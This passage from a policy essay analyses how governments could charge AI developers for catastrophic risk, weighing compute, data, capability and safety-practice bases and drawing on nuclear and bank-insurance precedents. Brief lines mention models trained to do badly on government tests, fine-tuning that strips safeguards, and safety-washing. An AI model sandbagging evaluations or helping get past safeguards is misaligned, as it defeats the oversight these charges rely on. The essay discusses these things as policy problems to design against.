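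The simplest reply to Weitzman is to cap the loss. Nordhaus cites a proof that an upper limit on the uncertain quantity rules out the unbounded result. Weitzman had already argued that the resulting finite number can still be uncomfortably large and depends on where the cap is set. In the example, a cap of $1 trillion gives an expected loss of $1 billion, a quarter of the figure without a cap. A government therefore need not set an infinite charge, but its choice of cap largely decides the amount.

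### How much to spend on safety

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. In Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for a period of, say, ten years. At the end of it, AI either kills everyone or doesn't, and spending more on safety lowers the chance that it does. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

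*s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V*

Here *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. For a rough lower bound, Jones takes *η* as 0.01 and *δ* as 1%. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times yearly consumption per person, so *V* is about 180. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of GDP a year.

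His full calculation allows *η* to change with spending. The baseline case assumes a 1% risk over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the answer changes with one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending per year, as a share of GDP |
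|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk at random from between 0% and 2% and varying most of the other assumptions. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, and the answer was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. For the US, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026). When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

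In a third of the original simulations, however, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. With a risk of 0.1% and the other baseline assumptions, even the first dollar of safety spending would not be worth it. Jones chose the ranges himself, so these percentages show how sensitive the answer is, not how likely the spending is to be worth it.

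Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reached a similarly large figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They found that even at a risk of about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever. They assume this payment would eliminate the risk, whereas Jones allows for safety measures that partly fail.

### Why the charge differs from the spending

How much a developer should spend on safety depends on how well the spending works, while the charge should reflect the risk that remains. If a training run has a one in a million chance of causing extinction, the developer owes $4.8 billion. If a $100 million safeguard would halve that risk and nothing else would help, the developer should buy the safeguard and would still owe $2.4 billion.

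If no safeguard worked at all, the efficient spending would be zero and the charge would stay at $4.8 billion. The charge would then serve only to discourage the run. Jones's model has no place for this effect because he takes it as given that AI will go ahead. (In an earlier paper, he asked whether it should, and found that society could accept fairly large risks if AI also lowered death rates.)

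If the charge is correct, the government can leave spending on safeguards to the developer. To fund public research, though, Jones suggests taxing the advanced chips used for AI. The revenue needed depends on which research would help, not on the full expected loss.

### Choosing an amount a government could use

A government could charge the full expected loss, including deaths, which is the correct amount if the estimated probability is right. But for a loss of $4.8 quadrillion, an error of one in a million in the probability changes the charge by $4.8 billion.

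A capped charge counts every loss above a chosen limit as equal to the limit. With a cap of $1 trillion, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction costs $100 million, which a large developer could easily pay. But halving the risk would save only $50 million, so the developer would turn down a $100 million safeguard that did so. It would also have no financial reason to choose a system that might cause a $1 trillion disaster over one that was equally likely to kill everyone.

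The government could instead work backwards from a safeguard it wants developers to buy. If the safeguard costs *C* and removes a fraction *f* of the risk, the lowest charge that makes it worth buying is

*T = C / f*

as long as the charge falls in proportion to the risk. For the $100 million safeguard that halves the risk, *T* is $200 million. A developer that buys it would owe $100 million, and the saving would just cover the cost, so the government would set the charge slightly higher.

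This formula does not include the probability of extinction or the value of a life. The government needs them only to check that the safeguard is worth its cost to society. If extinction is valued as a loss of $4.8 quadrillion, the safeguard is worth buying when the risk is above 1 in 24 million. People who disagree about whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million can therefore all accept that it is worth buying.

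The table compares the methods for a run that is worth $3 billion to its developer, ignoring the developer's own losses in a disaster.

| Method | Risk above which the developer buys the safeguard | Risk above which it cancels the run |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss of $4.8 quadrillion | 1 in 24 million | 1 in 830,000 |
| Loss capped at $100 trillion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Loss capped at $1 trillion | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 170 |
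| Charge based on the safeguard's cost | Any risk | Never |

The last row also shows the main weakness of a cost-based charge. At slightly over $200 million, it would never stop a run worth $3 billion, even one with a 10% chance of killing everyone. It also wouldn't encourage developers to adopt better safeguards that cost much more. A new safeguard that cost $1 billion and removed 90% of the risk would reduce the developer's charge by only about $180 million. To make it worth adopting, the government would have to raise the charge to more than $1.1 billion, which it could do only after learning that the safeguard existed. Developers would have a reason to keep quiet about it, or to exaggerate its cost so that the government thought it was not worth requiring.

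A cost-based charge is still the easiest of these to defend as a minimum, because people need to agree only that the danger is not negligible. A government could raise it as better safeguards became available, and use a permit system to refuse runs that were too dangerous at any affordable price. It could choose the cap for a capped charge in the same way. The cap would have to be at least $2 trillion to make developers buy the $100 million safeguard at a risk of 1 in 10,000, and at least $200 trillion at a risk of 1 in a million.

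## Choosing what to charge on

A developer that faces a charge will look for ways to lower it. Whether this also makes the developer safer depends on the charge base, the measured quantity on which the government levies the charge.

Suppose two developers, each worth $50 billion, train models with the same amount of computing power. One has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The other is more careful and has a 0.01% chance. A charge for the expected uncovered loss would cost the careless developer $950 million and the careful one $95 million. A tax on computing power that raised the same total would cost them $522.5 million each, so the careful developer would pay $427.5 million too much and the careless one would pay too little by the same amount. If the careless developer then halved its risk, its risk charge would fall by $475 million, but its compute tax would not fall.

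Like the activity tax in Shavell's model, the compute tax might lead both companies to train smaller models, but it would not make them more careful. This is why Weil thinks AI has no equivalent of a tonne of carbon. The table compares six possible bases for the charge.

| Charge base | How well it tracks risk | How easily a government can measure it | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
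| Training compute | Roughly, but it ignores precautions | Fairly easily | Use more efficient algorithms |
| Effective compute | Better as algorithms improve, but it ignores precautions | Less easily, because algorithms are secret | Hide efficiency gains |
| Training data and model size | Much like compute | Fairly easily | Train on less data, or in separate pieces |
| Dangerous capabilities in tests | Well for what a model can do, poorly for how well its developer guards it | With difficulty, and mostly after training | Make the model do badly in tests |
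| Revenue or tokens sold | Poorly | Easily for revenue, less so for tokens | Use the model internally or give it away |
| Audited safety practice | Well, if the precautions work | With difficulty | Adopt precautions that exist mainly on paper |

### Computing power

Large training runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so an inspector can estimate the compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Sammet and Wale point out that most such servers already log what their users do. They would require companies to keep these logs for at least a year, and would treat switching off logging as serious tax evasion.

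The main problem with taxing raw compute is that algorithms improve. Suppose a model with a certain dangerous capability takes 100 units of compute to train, and the tax is $5 million a unit, or $500 million. If better algorithms halve the compute needed each year, the tax on an equally dangerous model falls to $62.5 million after three years.

Effective compute, which Trout would use for his threshold, corrects for this. After three years the government would multiply each unit by eight, and the bill would still be $500 million. But someone has to estimate the multiplier, and a developer that secretly found a method four times as efficient as its rivals' would pay only a quarter of what it should. The government could compare the finished model's abilities with those of older models and send a second bill, though by then the training run would be over.

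A threshold gives developers another way to avoid the charge. Faivre and Cen call size thresholds brittle because companies will restructure to stay below them. If the whole $500 million became due at 100 units, a developer planning to use 101 would cut its run to 99 and owe nothing. Charging only for units above the threshold is better, because the developer would then owe $5 million for the 101-unit run. The law would also have to count a company's subsidiaries together, or the company could divide its training among them.

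### The data tax

Sammet and Wale wrote their proposal for a hackathon on slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence. A flat fee per byte of training data would have made genetics and medical imaging expensive, because both use huge datasets without creating much danger. So they also counted the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In its simplest form, without an exemption for small models, their tax is

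*T = c × P × D*

where *P* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of bytes of new training data, and *c* is a rate that depends on the type of data. In their example, a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text pays $1 billion, which they put at 200 times the cost of training it. At the same rate, a medical model with 10 million parameters and one terabyte of data would pay about $1,270.

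Training in stages would not reduce the bill. If the large model were later trained on another 4.5 terabytes, its developer would owe another $100 million. The developer also could not change one parameter and call the result a new model, because Sammet and Wale would count a model as new only if its training started from constant or random values.

They considered a formula that rises more steeply with size, which would spare small models and make large ones unaffordable. But a steep formula could let a more efficient model escape almost all of the tax. Suppose the government sets the tax at $1 trillion for the smallest model it thinks could be dangerous, and someone then achieves the same abilities with half the parameters. The tax would fall to $500 billion under the simple formula, which is still prohibitive, but it might fall to $1 million under a steep one.

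A reader suggested that developers might train a large model in pieces and then join them. Ten pieces, each with a tenth of the parameters and a different tenth of the data, would together owe a tenth of the original tax. It is unclear whether pieces trained this way would work as well as one large model.

The computing needed for ordinary training is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so this tax is close to a compute tax and doesn't account for precautions either. It could even discourage some of them, since a developer would pay more tax for using data that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. It also undercounts training in which a model practises on problems and learns from its own attempts, which can use a lot of computing and little new data. The tax makes more sense as a way to slow the whole field, which was its intended purpose.

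### Capabilities, sales and safety practice

A charge on dangerous capabilities tracks the risk more closely. If the bill depended on how much a model could help someone make a virus, a developer could lower it by leaving virology out of the training data, which would make the model less dangerous. But a developer could also train the model to do badly on the government's tests. The same capability is also much more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one the developer guards closely.

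Faivre and Cen discuss a version of this in which companies pay less tax if their systems do well on tests of safety, fairness or privacy. They warn that the government would have to keep updating the tests and watch for companies gaming them. Reducing the tax gradually as scores improve would be better than setting a single pass mark, which would give developers no reason to improve once they had passed.

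Revenue is the easiest base to measure because companies already record it, but it has little to do with catastrophic risk. A revenue-based charge would be large for a harmless homework assistant with millions of customers and zero for a dangerous model with none.

Tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, are a worse basis for a charge. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) explain in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* that each company defines its own tokens and can change the definition, so the same prompt may contain different numbers of tokens on different systems. If the tax were a fixed amount per token, a company could halve its bill by making each token stand for twice as much text. Robot taxes have a similar problem. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for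 Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

Charging on audited safety practice, which the proposed index for AI catastrophe bonds would measure, is the most direct way to reward care. But a charge based only on safety practice ignores how much damage a model could do. A start-up with poor safeguards and a harmless model would pay more than a careful company with a frontier model. A sensible charge needs separate measures of how dangerous a model is and what precautions its developer takes.

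### Internal models and later modifications

A charge on sales misses models that a developer uses only internally. Faivre and Cen argue that the government should tax a product close to production when producing it is dangerous and the harm is hard to reverse. They also note that a tax on buying data-centre time would encourage large companies to build their own data centres. A fixed charge per unit of computing, including computing on a company's own machines, would prevent that. A tax on electricity would also cover internal use, but a company could pay less tax by buying more efficient chips, which would not make its models safer.

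A fee before training covers internal models, but gives the developer no reason to supervise them after paying. The government could charge separately for use. Suppose training a model carries a 0.02% risk of the trillion-dollar loss and each year of running it carries a 0.08% risk. The $50 billion developer would owe $190 million before training and $760 million for each year it ran the model, whether or not it had any customers. If closer supervision halved the risk from running the model, the developer would save $380 million a year.

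Developers keep training models after the main run to add skills or change how they behave. Other companies do the same to adapt a model to their own work, and Faivre and Cen worry that taxing every kind of training would discourage them. Most of this training is harmless, but someone can also use it to remove a model's safeguards with very little computing. If that took 0.01% of the original run's compute, it would add $50,000 to a $500 million compute tax. A better rule would exempt routine changes and require a new assessment when a change adds a dangerous capability or weakens a safeguard.

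If customers modify a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can control what they do and should pay for the risk. Once anyone can download the model, neither the developer nor the government can keep track of the changes, so the developer should pay for likely changes when it releases the model. If release would raise the risk from 0.01% to 0.05%, the charge would rise from $95 million to $475 million. A company that later raised the risk by another 0.02 percentage points would owe about $200 million, assuming it had few assets. It should not also pay for the original 0.05%, because the first developer already has.

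Faivre and Cen mention that a tax aimed at profit-driven harms might exempt models with freely available parameters. The same exemption in a risk charge could leave some of the most dangerous releases uncharged.

### A compute charge with rebates

The government could charge for effective compute and return part of the money to developers that take verified precautions. The charge would be

*T = r × C × (1 − s)*

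where *C* is effective compute, *r* is the expected uncovered loss per unit for a developer that takes no special precautions, and *s* is the rebate. If the two developers at the start of this section each used 100 units at $9.5 million a unit, both would owe $950 million before rebates. The careful one, whose precautions remove 90% of the risk, would get back $855 million and end up paying the correct $95 million.

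The rate *r* still depends on an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but the rebate depends only on the proportion by which a precaution lowers that probability, which is often easier to estimate. Suppose outside testers get past a model's safeguards in 10% of attempts, and the developer improves the safeguards until the testers succeed in only 1%. If nothing else changes, the risk from that kind of misuse has fallen by about 90%, whether it started at 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

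The government should apply each rebate to the charge that remains after the previous one. Two precautions that each halve the risk leave a quarter of it, but adding two 50% rebates together would reduce the charge to zero. Even applying them in sequence is too generous if the precautions can fail for the same reason, as in Fouchier's calculation for his virus laboratory, so the government should also cap the total rebate.

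A more serious danger is rewarding precautions that do nothing. If a useless safety procedure cost $10 million and earned a 20% rebate on a $1 billion charge, the developer would save $190 million. Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, calls this problem "safety-washing". He proposes making companies document their safety work in detail, and drawing on industry benchmarks and the tax authority's experience of judging research claims. But companies that are good at safety-washing will also be good at producing convincing documents. Rebates should depend mainly on what outside testers find, and the government should collect the full charge first and pay any rebate after the testers have finished.

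Arbel would also give tax credits for spending on safety research and impose surcharges on unsafe AI. A credit is easier to administer than a rebate, but it rewards the amount a company spends, regardless of what the research achieves. It may also not benefit the companies that matter most. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not make a profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A credit against that tax would not help them now unless the government paid it in cash.

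A fixed list of approved precautions would give developers no reason to invent better ones. Developers should be able to claim a rebate for a new safeguard by showing testers that it works. With that addition, charging for compute and giving rebates for precautions is probably the most practical option, because inspectors can check how much compute a developer uses and the rebates still reward care.

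### Windfall taxes for catastrophic risk

In their July 2026 survey, Faivre and Cen match different harms from AI with different taxes. They consider taxes on electricity, water and computing for the strain that data centres put on local supplies. They suggest that windfall or excess-profit taxes may be appropriate for catastrophic and biological risks from large models. These taxes would fall on the companies that gain most from building such models, and the government would not have to define "large model".

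They acknowledge that a windfall tax does not put a price on particular harms. Suppose the government took half of all profits above $10 billion. A developer that made $12 billion would owe $1 billion whether its risk of causing a catastrophe was 0.1% or 0.01%. Spending $100 million on a safeguard would cut its tax by $50 million, but so would spending the same amount on advertising.

According to the survey, a tax does more to correct behaviour when its base is closer to the harmful activity, and more to redistribute money when its base is closer to profits. By that test, a windfall tax could pay for oversight of dangerous models but would do little to make developers more careful.

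Another of their suggestions is to decide which companies to tax by how they advertise themselves. A company that sold its product as AI would owe the AI tax, and nobody would have to argue about what counts as AI. For a risk charge this could backfire, because developers would have a reason to play down what their models can do.

### Whether current proposals price the risk

Most American proposals to tax AI are about jobs, inequality or data centres. None of the 34 taxes in Ramzanali's list has catastrophic risk in its name. The table shows whether a developer could lower its bill by making a catastrophe less likely.

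| Proposal | What the payment depends on | Would a safer developer pay less? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's stock tax | Half the company's stock | No | Bill in Congress |
| Casar, Foushee and Jacobs's token tax | Value of tokens or revenue | No | Bill in Congress |
| Warren's energy tax | Data centres' electricity use | No | Proposal |
| Frazier's AI Superfund | Public costs after harm | Possibly, if courts could trace the harm | Proposal |
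| Virginia's electricity tax | Data centres' electricity use | No | Approved by state lawmakers |

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would make AI companies hand over half their stock once their annual AI sales reached $200 million. Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) reports his estimate that this would create a fund worth nearly $7 trillion. The fund would pay out 5% a year, which is about $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. A careful and a careless company of the same value would give up the same amount. The bill could still affect safety without putting a price on risk, because a public commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought would hurt people.

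Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) reports that the bill would also apply to companies such as Nvidia, Tesla and Dell. The headline wrongly describes the yearly payment as monthly.

Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the token tax as a House bill in August 2026. Companies would pay a percentage of the value of their tokens or of their AI revenue, whichever raised more. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the rates would start at 2% and 3% and rise with unemployment. Taxing tokens by value avoids some of the problems with counting them. The bill also shows that Congress could write a tax whose rate follows a measured harm, although unemployment is far easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe.

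Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund, part of a policy roadmap, would use contributions from technology companies to support workers, infrastructure and environmental repairs. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026 that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. Both are mainly ways to share the gains from AI.

Kevin Frazier's *Building an AI Superfund* (2024) comes closest to proposing a charge for harm. It is modeled on a Vermont law that makes the largest emitters of greenhouse gases pay a share of the state's climate costs. If AI caused a wave of cyberattacks, the developers would pay part of what the public spent on recovery. Despite its name, the scheme would charge developers after the damage, so it would have the same judgment-proof problem as ordinary liability.

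Frazier thinks dividing the bill may be easier than people expect, because a few companies make most of the leading models. But market share is a poor measure of blame. If two developers have equal shares but one company's models caused 90% of a $10 billion loss, splitting the bill by market share would charge each $5 billion, when they should pay $9 billion and $1 billion. Frazier also expects years of lawsuits over whether such laws punish companies for conduct that was legal at the time.

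Virginia's tax comes closest to an enacted charge, but it does not depend on how safe a model is. The federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Taxes, fees and the Senate

In American law, a fee normally pays for something the government does for the payer, such as granting a licence. A tax raises money for the public and need not give the payer anything in return. The Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), when it told the Federal Communications Commission to base its fees on the value that cable companies received.

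A $950 million risk charge would far exceed the value of any service to the developer, so it would almost certainly be a tax, which no agency could introduce without Congress. Trout's indemnity fee would be partly a payment to the government for taking over liability, and that part resembles a fee. The developer would get nothing in return for the part that covers extinction.

Congress would not have to set every rate itself. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld charges that made pipeline companies pay for their own safety regulation, and held that Congress could delegate the details whether the charges were fees or taxes. In 2025 it upheld a system in which the Federal Communications Commission decides every quarter how much telephone companies must pay into the Universal Service Fund. A law that told an agency to charge developers for their expected uncovered losses might therefore be upheld,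 if it explained clearly enough how to estimate those losses.

A fee is better suited to paying for a regulator. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal to fund a new federal authority with charter fees from AI companies. Jayapal's plan is a framework and not yet a bill. States could also charge frontier developers for the cost of overseeing them. California's legislature can pass a fee that covers reasonable regulatory costs with a simple majority, while a tax needs two-thirds. Fees that only cover a regulator's costs would probably be too small to change how developers train their models.

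A tax has the advantage in Congress. Faivre and Cen point out that it can pass through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve tax and spending bills by a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes. The president could still veto the tax.

Republicans are divided on taxing AI companies. Senator Mike Rounds worries that a tax would slow American AI and send development to other countries, while Senator Josh Hawley called the push for one "not bad", according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

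Passing the charge through reconciliation would also limit its design. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose. A compute charge that raised billions would probably survive an objection, but a licensing system probably would not. Rebates have a good chance of surviving because they change how much the charge raises, but detailed standards for the audits they depend on might need a separate law. A charge so high that every developer stopped training would raise nothing, and opponents could argue that it was really a ban.

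A later majority can undo such a charge in the same way. Congress used reconciliation in 2022 to pass a charge on methane emissions from oil and gas companies, and used it again in 2025 to postpone the charge until 2034. A developer deciding whether to spend several years building a better safeguard would have to consider whether the charge would last that long.

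## How earlier risk charges and funds have worked

No government has yet charged AI developers for catastrophic risk, but the United States has charged nuclear plants, banks, vaccine makers and electric utilities for the dangers they create. The table compares the four schemes.

| Scheme | Did a safer company pay less? | Did companies become safer? | Did the money cover the losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
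| Nuclear indemnity fee and pooled payments | No | Probably, but other pressures were at work | Yes so far, but not for the worst possible accidents |
| Bank deposit insurance | Slightly from 1993, rarely from 1996 to 2006, more since then | They changed how they borrowed, with less evidence on risk | Not in 2008–09 or 2023 without extra charges |
| Vaccine tax | No, though rates differed between vaccines until 1997 | No clear effect | Yes |
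| California wildfire fund | Hardly | Unclear | Perhaps not after one large fire |

### Nuclear power's layers of cover

In the 1950s, private companies hesitated to build nuclear plants because an accident might cost far more than the $60 million of cover that insurers would sell. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability for one accident to $560 million, and the government promised to pay the $500 million not covered by insurance.

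Congress later moved this burden onto the industry. From 1975, reactor owners had to promise to help pay for one another's accidents, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, the industry's own cover passed $560 million, and the government stopped indemnifying large reactors.

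The owner of a nuclear plant now buys $500 million of liability insurance for each site. For a site with one reactor, the average premium in 2025 was about $1.1 million, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. They may also owe a 5% surcharge, which would bring the total, including the site's insurance, to about $16.3 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

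Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. The site's insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors split the other $9.5 billion, which comes to $100 million per reactor. Federal regulations limit these payments to about $24.7 million per reactor in one year, so the owners would need just over four years to pay. The whole industry can contribute only about $2.3 billion a year, but victims would need much of the money immediately.

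This is close to the shared liability that Friedman proposes for AI developers, except that every reactor owes the same amount however safe it is. If the owner of the damaged reactor has no others, it pays only one ninety-fifth of the pooled cost, or about a cent for each dollar of damage to the public above $500 million. The owner still has a strong reason to avoid an accident, because it would lose the plant, but the pool adds little to that incentive.

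Friedman's plan has no fixed limit on what rivals pay, and the nuclear industry's experience suggests they would demand one. A representative of the industry's insurers told a Senate hearing in 2002 that very few utilities would accept unlimited responsibility for an accident on the other side of the country.

### An indemnity fee based on size

In return for the government's promise, reactor owners paid a standard indemnity fee of $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of heat the reactor could produce. The owner of a three-million-kilowatt reactor owed $90,000 a year for $500 million of cover. That premium would have been fair if the chance of a full payout was about 1 in 5,600 a year. Owners of badly run reactors paid the same fee as owners of well-run reactors of the same size.

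Trout points out that such a fee could encourage care only when a company chose the size of its reactor. The rate fell as private insurance replaced government indemnity. The regulations still set a minimum fee of $100 a year for any reactor, although large reactors no longer receive indemnity in return.

### Whether nuclear plants became safer

The best evidence of safer conduct concerns inspections. Trout writes that nuclear insurers' engineers regularly visit plants and share their recommendations with the owners. To join the industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, a company must also belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which carries out its own inspections. When one utility's managers ignored the institute's warnings, it sent them to the company's board and the NRC, and two top executives lost their jobs.

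Trout attributes this influence to peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of government action. An accident at one plant could damage every other plant's business. These pressures may well have made reactors safer, but they would have existed without the indemnity fee. The nuclear example supports requiring AI developers to join a body that can inspect them, however their charges are calculated.

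Arceneaux and colleagues acknowledge that indemnity can weaken the incentive to prevent the largest accidents. Once the damage exceeds an owner's liability, a release that contaminates a whole region may cost the owner no more than a much smaller one. This is the judgment-proof problem again, but here both the law and the company's assets limit what the owner pays.

### Whether the nuclear money was enough

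The money has covered every American nuclear accident so far. The worst was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, after which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. That was well below their cover at the time, which was $140 million according to the NRC and $160 million according to Arceneaux and colleagues. Liability insurance did not cover the cleanup, which cost about $973 million. The NRC now requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance for damage at the site.

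The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $200 billion of damage, about 12 times what the American system can pay. Arceneaux and colleagues do not expect an American accident to cost that much. They collected estimates of the most expensive accident engineers had modelled at each of several plants. The estimates ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion, and an accident at the top of that range would leave about $40 billion unpaid.

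Congress has promised to consider further relief in that case but has not guaranteed any amount. The pool also shrinks by about $158 million each time a reactor closes. Raising the limit per reactor could make up for this, but Arceneaux and colleagues estimate that the companies they studied could afford at most $20 million to $50 million a year for each reactor. Smaller companies and those with several reactors might struggle to pay more.

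### Why estimates of the nuclear subsidy differ

Because the law limits liability, the public bears part of the risk without being paid for it. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated this subsidy to reactor owners at about $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and $22 million after Congress raised the industry's contribution in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and reduced the later figure to about $2.3 million.

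Both pairs of economists used the premiums insurers charged for existing cover to estimate the cost of cover that insurers did not sell. This is a sensible way to use insurers' knowledge, but the premiums mostly reflect accidents costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The estimate depends on how quickly accidents become less likely as they become more expensive, and the premiums provide little evidence of that.

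The engineers' figures give a lower estimate of the subsidy. For the Fermi 2 reactor in Michigan, the engineers put the chance of the $57 billion accident at about 1 in 139,000 a year, which makes the expected loss above the industry's current cover about $290,000 a year. This estimate includes only one type of accident and leaves out any that the engineers did not foresee, so the full subsidy must be larger.

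An insurance research company in Leipzig reached a much higher figure in 2011, in a study for Germany's renewable energy association. It put the damage from a worst-case accident at about €6.1 trillion. At 2% interest, a fund would need about €72 billion a year from reactor owners to reach that sum in 50 years, or €19.5 billion a year to reach it in 100 years. Over 100 years, the payments would add €0.14 per kilowatt-hour to the cost of nuclear electricity if Germany's 17 reactors shared one fund, and €2.36 if each had its own.

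This is the cost of filling a fund, which is much higher than the expected loss. If one reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing €6.1 trillion in damage, its expected loss would be €61 million a year. Filling its own fund in 50 years would cost nearly 1,200 times as much. The sponsor had an interest in a high number, but the method accounts for most of the difference.

An AI charge could cause the same confusion. For a 0.1% annual chance of a $1 trillion loss, of which $950 billion is uncovered, the developer in the earlier examples owes $950 million a year. That is enough to make the developer consider the risk. Building a fund that could pay victims the full $950 billion would take $19 billion a year for 50 years, without interest, and the fund would fall short if the disaster happened sooner.

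### Bank premiums that barely followed risk

Deposit insurance protects customers when a bank fails, and banks pay for it through premiums. For nearly 60 years, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) charged every bank the same rate. After a wave of failures in the 1980s, Congress told the agency to charge riskier banks more. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) describes how the FDIC did this from 1993.

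The FDIC divided banks into nine groups according to their capital, which absorbs losses, and their ratings from government examiners. The ratings could reflect things examiners learned that did not appear in a bank's accounts, and including capital gave a weak bank a clear way to reduce its bill. Examiners' ratings and a similar incentive would both suit a compute charge with rebates.

However, the rates differed much less than the risks. The table shows the rates for the safest and riskiest groups, and the share of banks in each that failed within five years. The first two failure rates are based on data from 1985 to 2000, and the last is based on data from 2007 to 2012.

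| Period | Safest group, cents per $100 | Riskiest group, cents per $100 | Failures in safest group | Failures in riskiest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–95 | 23 | 31 | 0.77% | 28.84% |
| 1996–2006 | 0 | 27 | 0.77% | 28.84% |
| 2007–08 | 5 | 43 | 0.51% | 60.60% |

In 1993, banks in the riskiest group paid deposit insurance rates 35% higher than banks in the safest group, although banks like them had failed 37 times as often. The FDIC kept the rates close together partly because it needed to rebuild its fund, and most of the available money was in healthy banks. It also feared that charging weak banks a premium that matched their risk would make some of them fail, which would cost the fund more than the premium raised.

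A government might feel the same pressure with AI. In the previous section's example, the correct charges are $950 million for the careless developer and $95 million for the careful one. If the government raised the same total but set the charges as close together as the FDIC's 1993 rates, the careless developer would owe about $600 million and the careful one about $445 million. The careless developer could then save only $155 million by becoming as careful as its rival, compared with $855 million under accurate charges.

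The government has less reason to protect a financially weak AI developer than a weak bank. When a bank fails, the deposit insurer has to pay the bank's depositors, but a developer that cancels a training run because it cannot pay the charge removes the danger from that run.

### Ten years of free insurance

Congress made the problem worse by tying premiums to the size of the fund. A 1996 law barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalized, highly rated banks while the fund held at least 1.25% of the deposits it insured. About 95% of banks then paid nothing for ten years.

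The FDIC's chairman testified in 2005 that more than 1,100 new banks had joined the deposit insurance system without ever paying a premium. Together they held $262 billion of deposits. Older banks had built up the fund, which covered fast-growing newcomers at no charge.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Reform Act of 2005, which became law in February 2006, let the FDIC charge every bank again. The agency reduced its nine risk groups to four and, from 2007, charged nearly all banks five to seven cents per $100 of deposits. New banks in the safest group had to pay that group's top rate because they failed more often than established ones. But Congress also gave older banks $4.7 billion in credits for past payments, and the FDIC expected these to cover most banks' bills at first.

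The decade of free insurance is probably the most useful warning for AI. A fund can be full because recent losses have been few, even while companies are taking on more risk. Suppose five AI developers each owe $950 million a year, and the law stops the charges when their fund reaches $10 billion. The charges would end after just over two years, whether or not AI had become safer. A charge meant to deter risk should not depend on how much money is already in the fund.

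### Whether premiums changed what banks did

The failure rates in the table show that the FDIC could identify risky banks, but not that higher charges made those banks safer. The groups would have failed at different rates even if they had all paid the same.

There is better evidence that banks responded when the FDIC changed the base on which it charged premiums. Until 2011 that base was a bank's domestic deposits, so a bank could pay less by borrowing in other ways. Congress then replaced it with total assets minus tangible equity, which is roughly all of a bank's liabilities. Garnett and colleagues cite a 2013 study from the Bank for International Settlements, which found that American banks, especially large ones, moved from volatile wholesale borrowing towards more stable deposits. American branches of foreign banks, which the change did not affect, did not do this.

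That comparison makes it more likely that the new base caused the shift, although other banking reforms took effect at about the same time. It covers only how banks borrowed, so it doesn't show whether they made safer loans. AI developers would probably also respond to what their charge is based on.

### Predicting failures that had not happened

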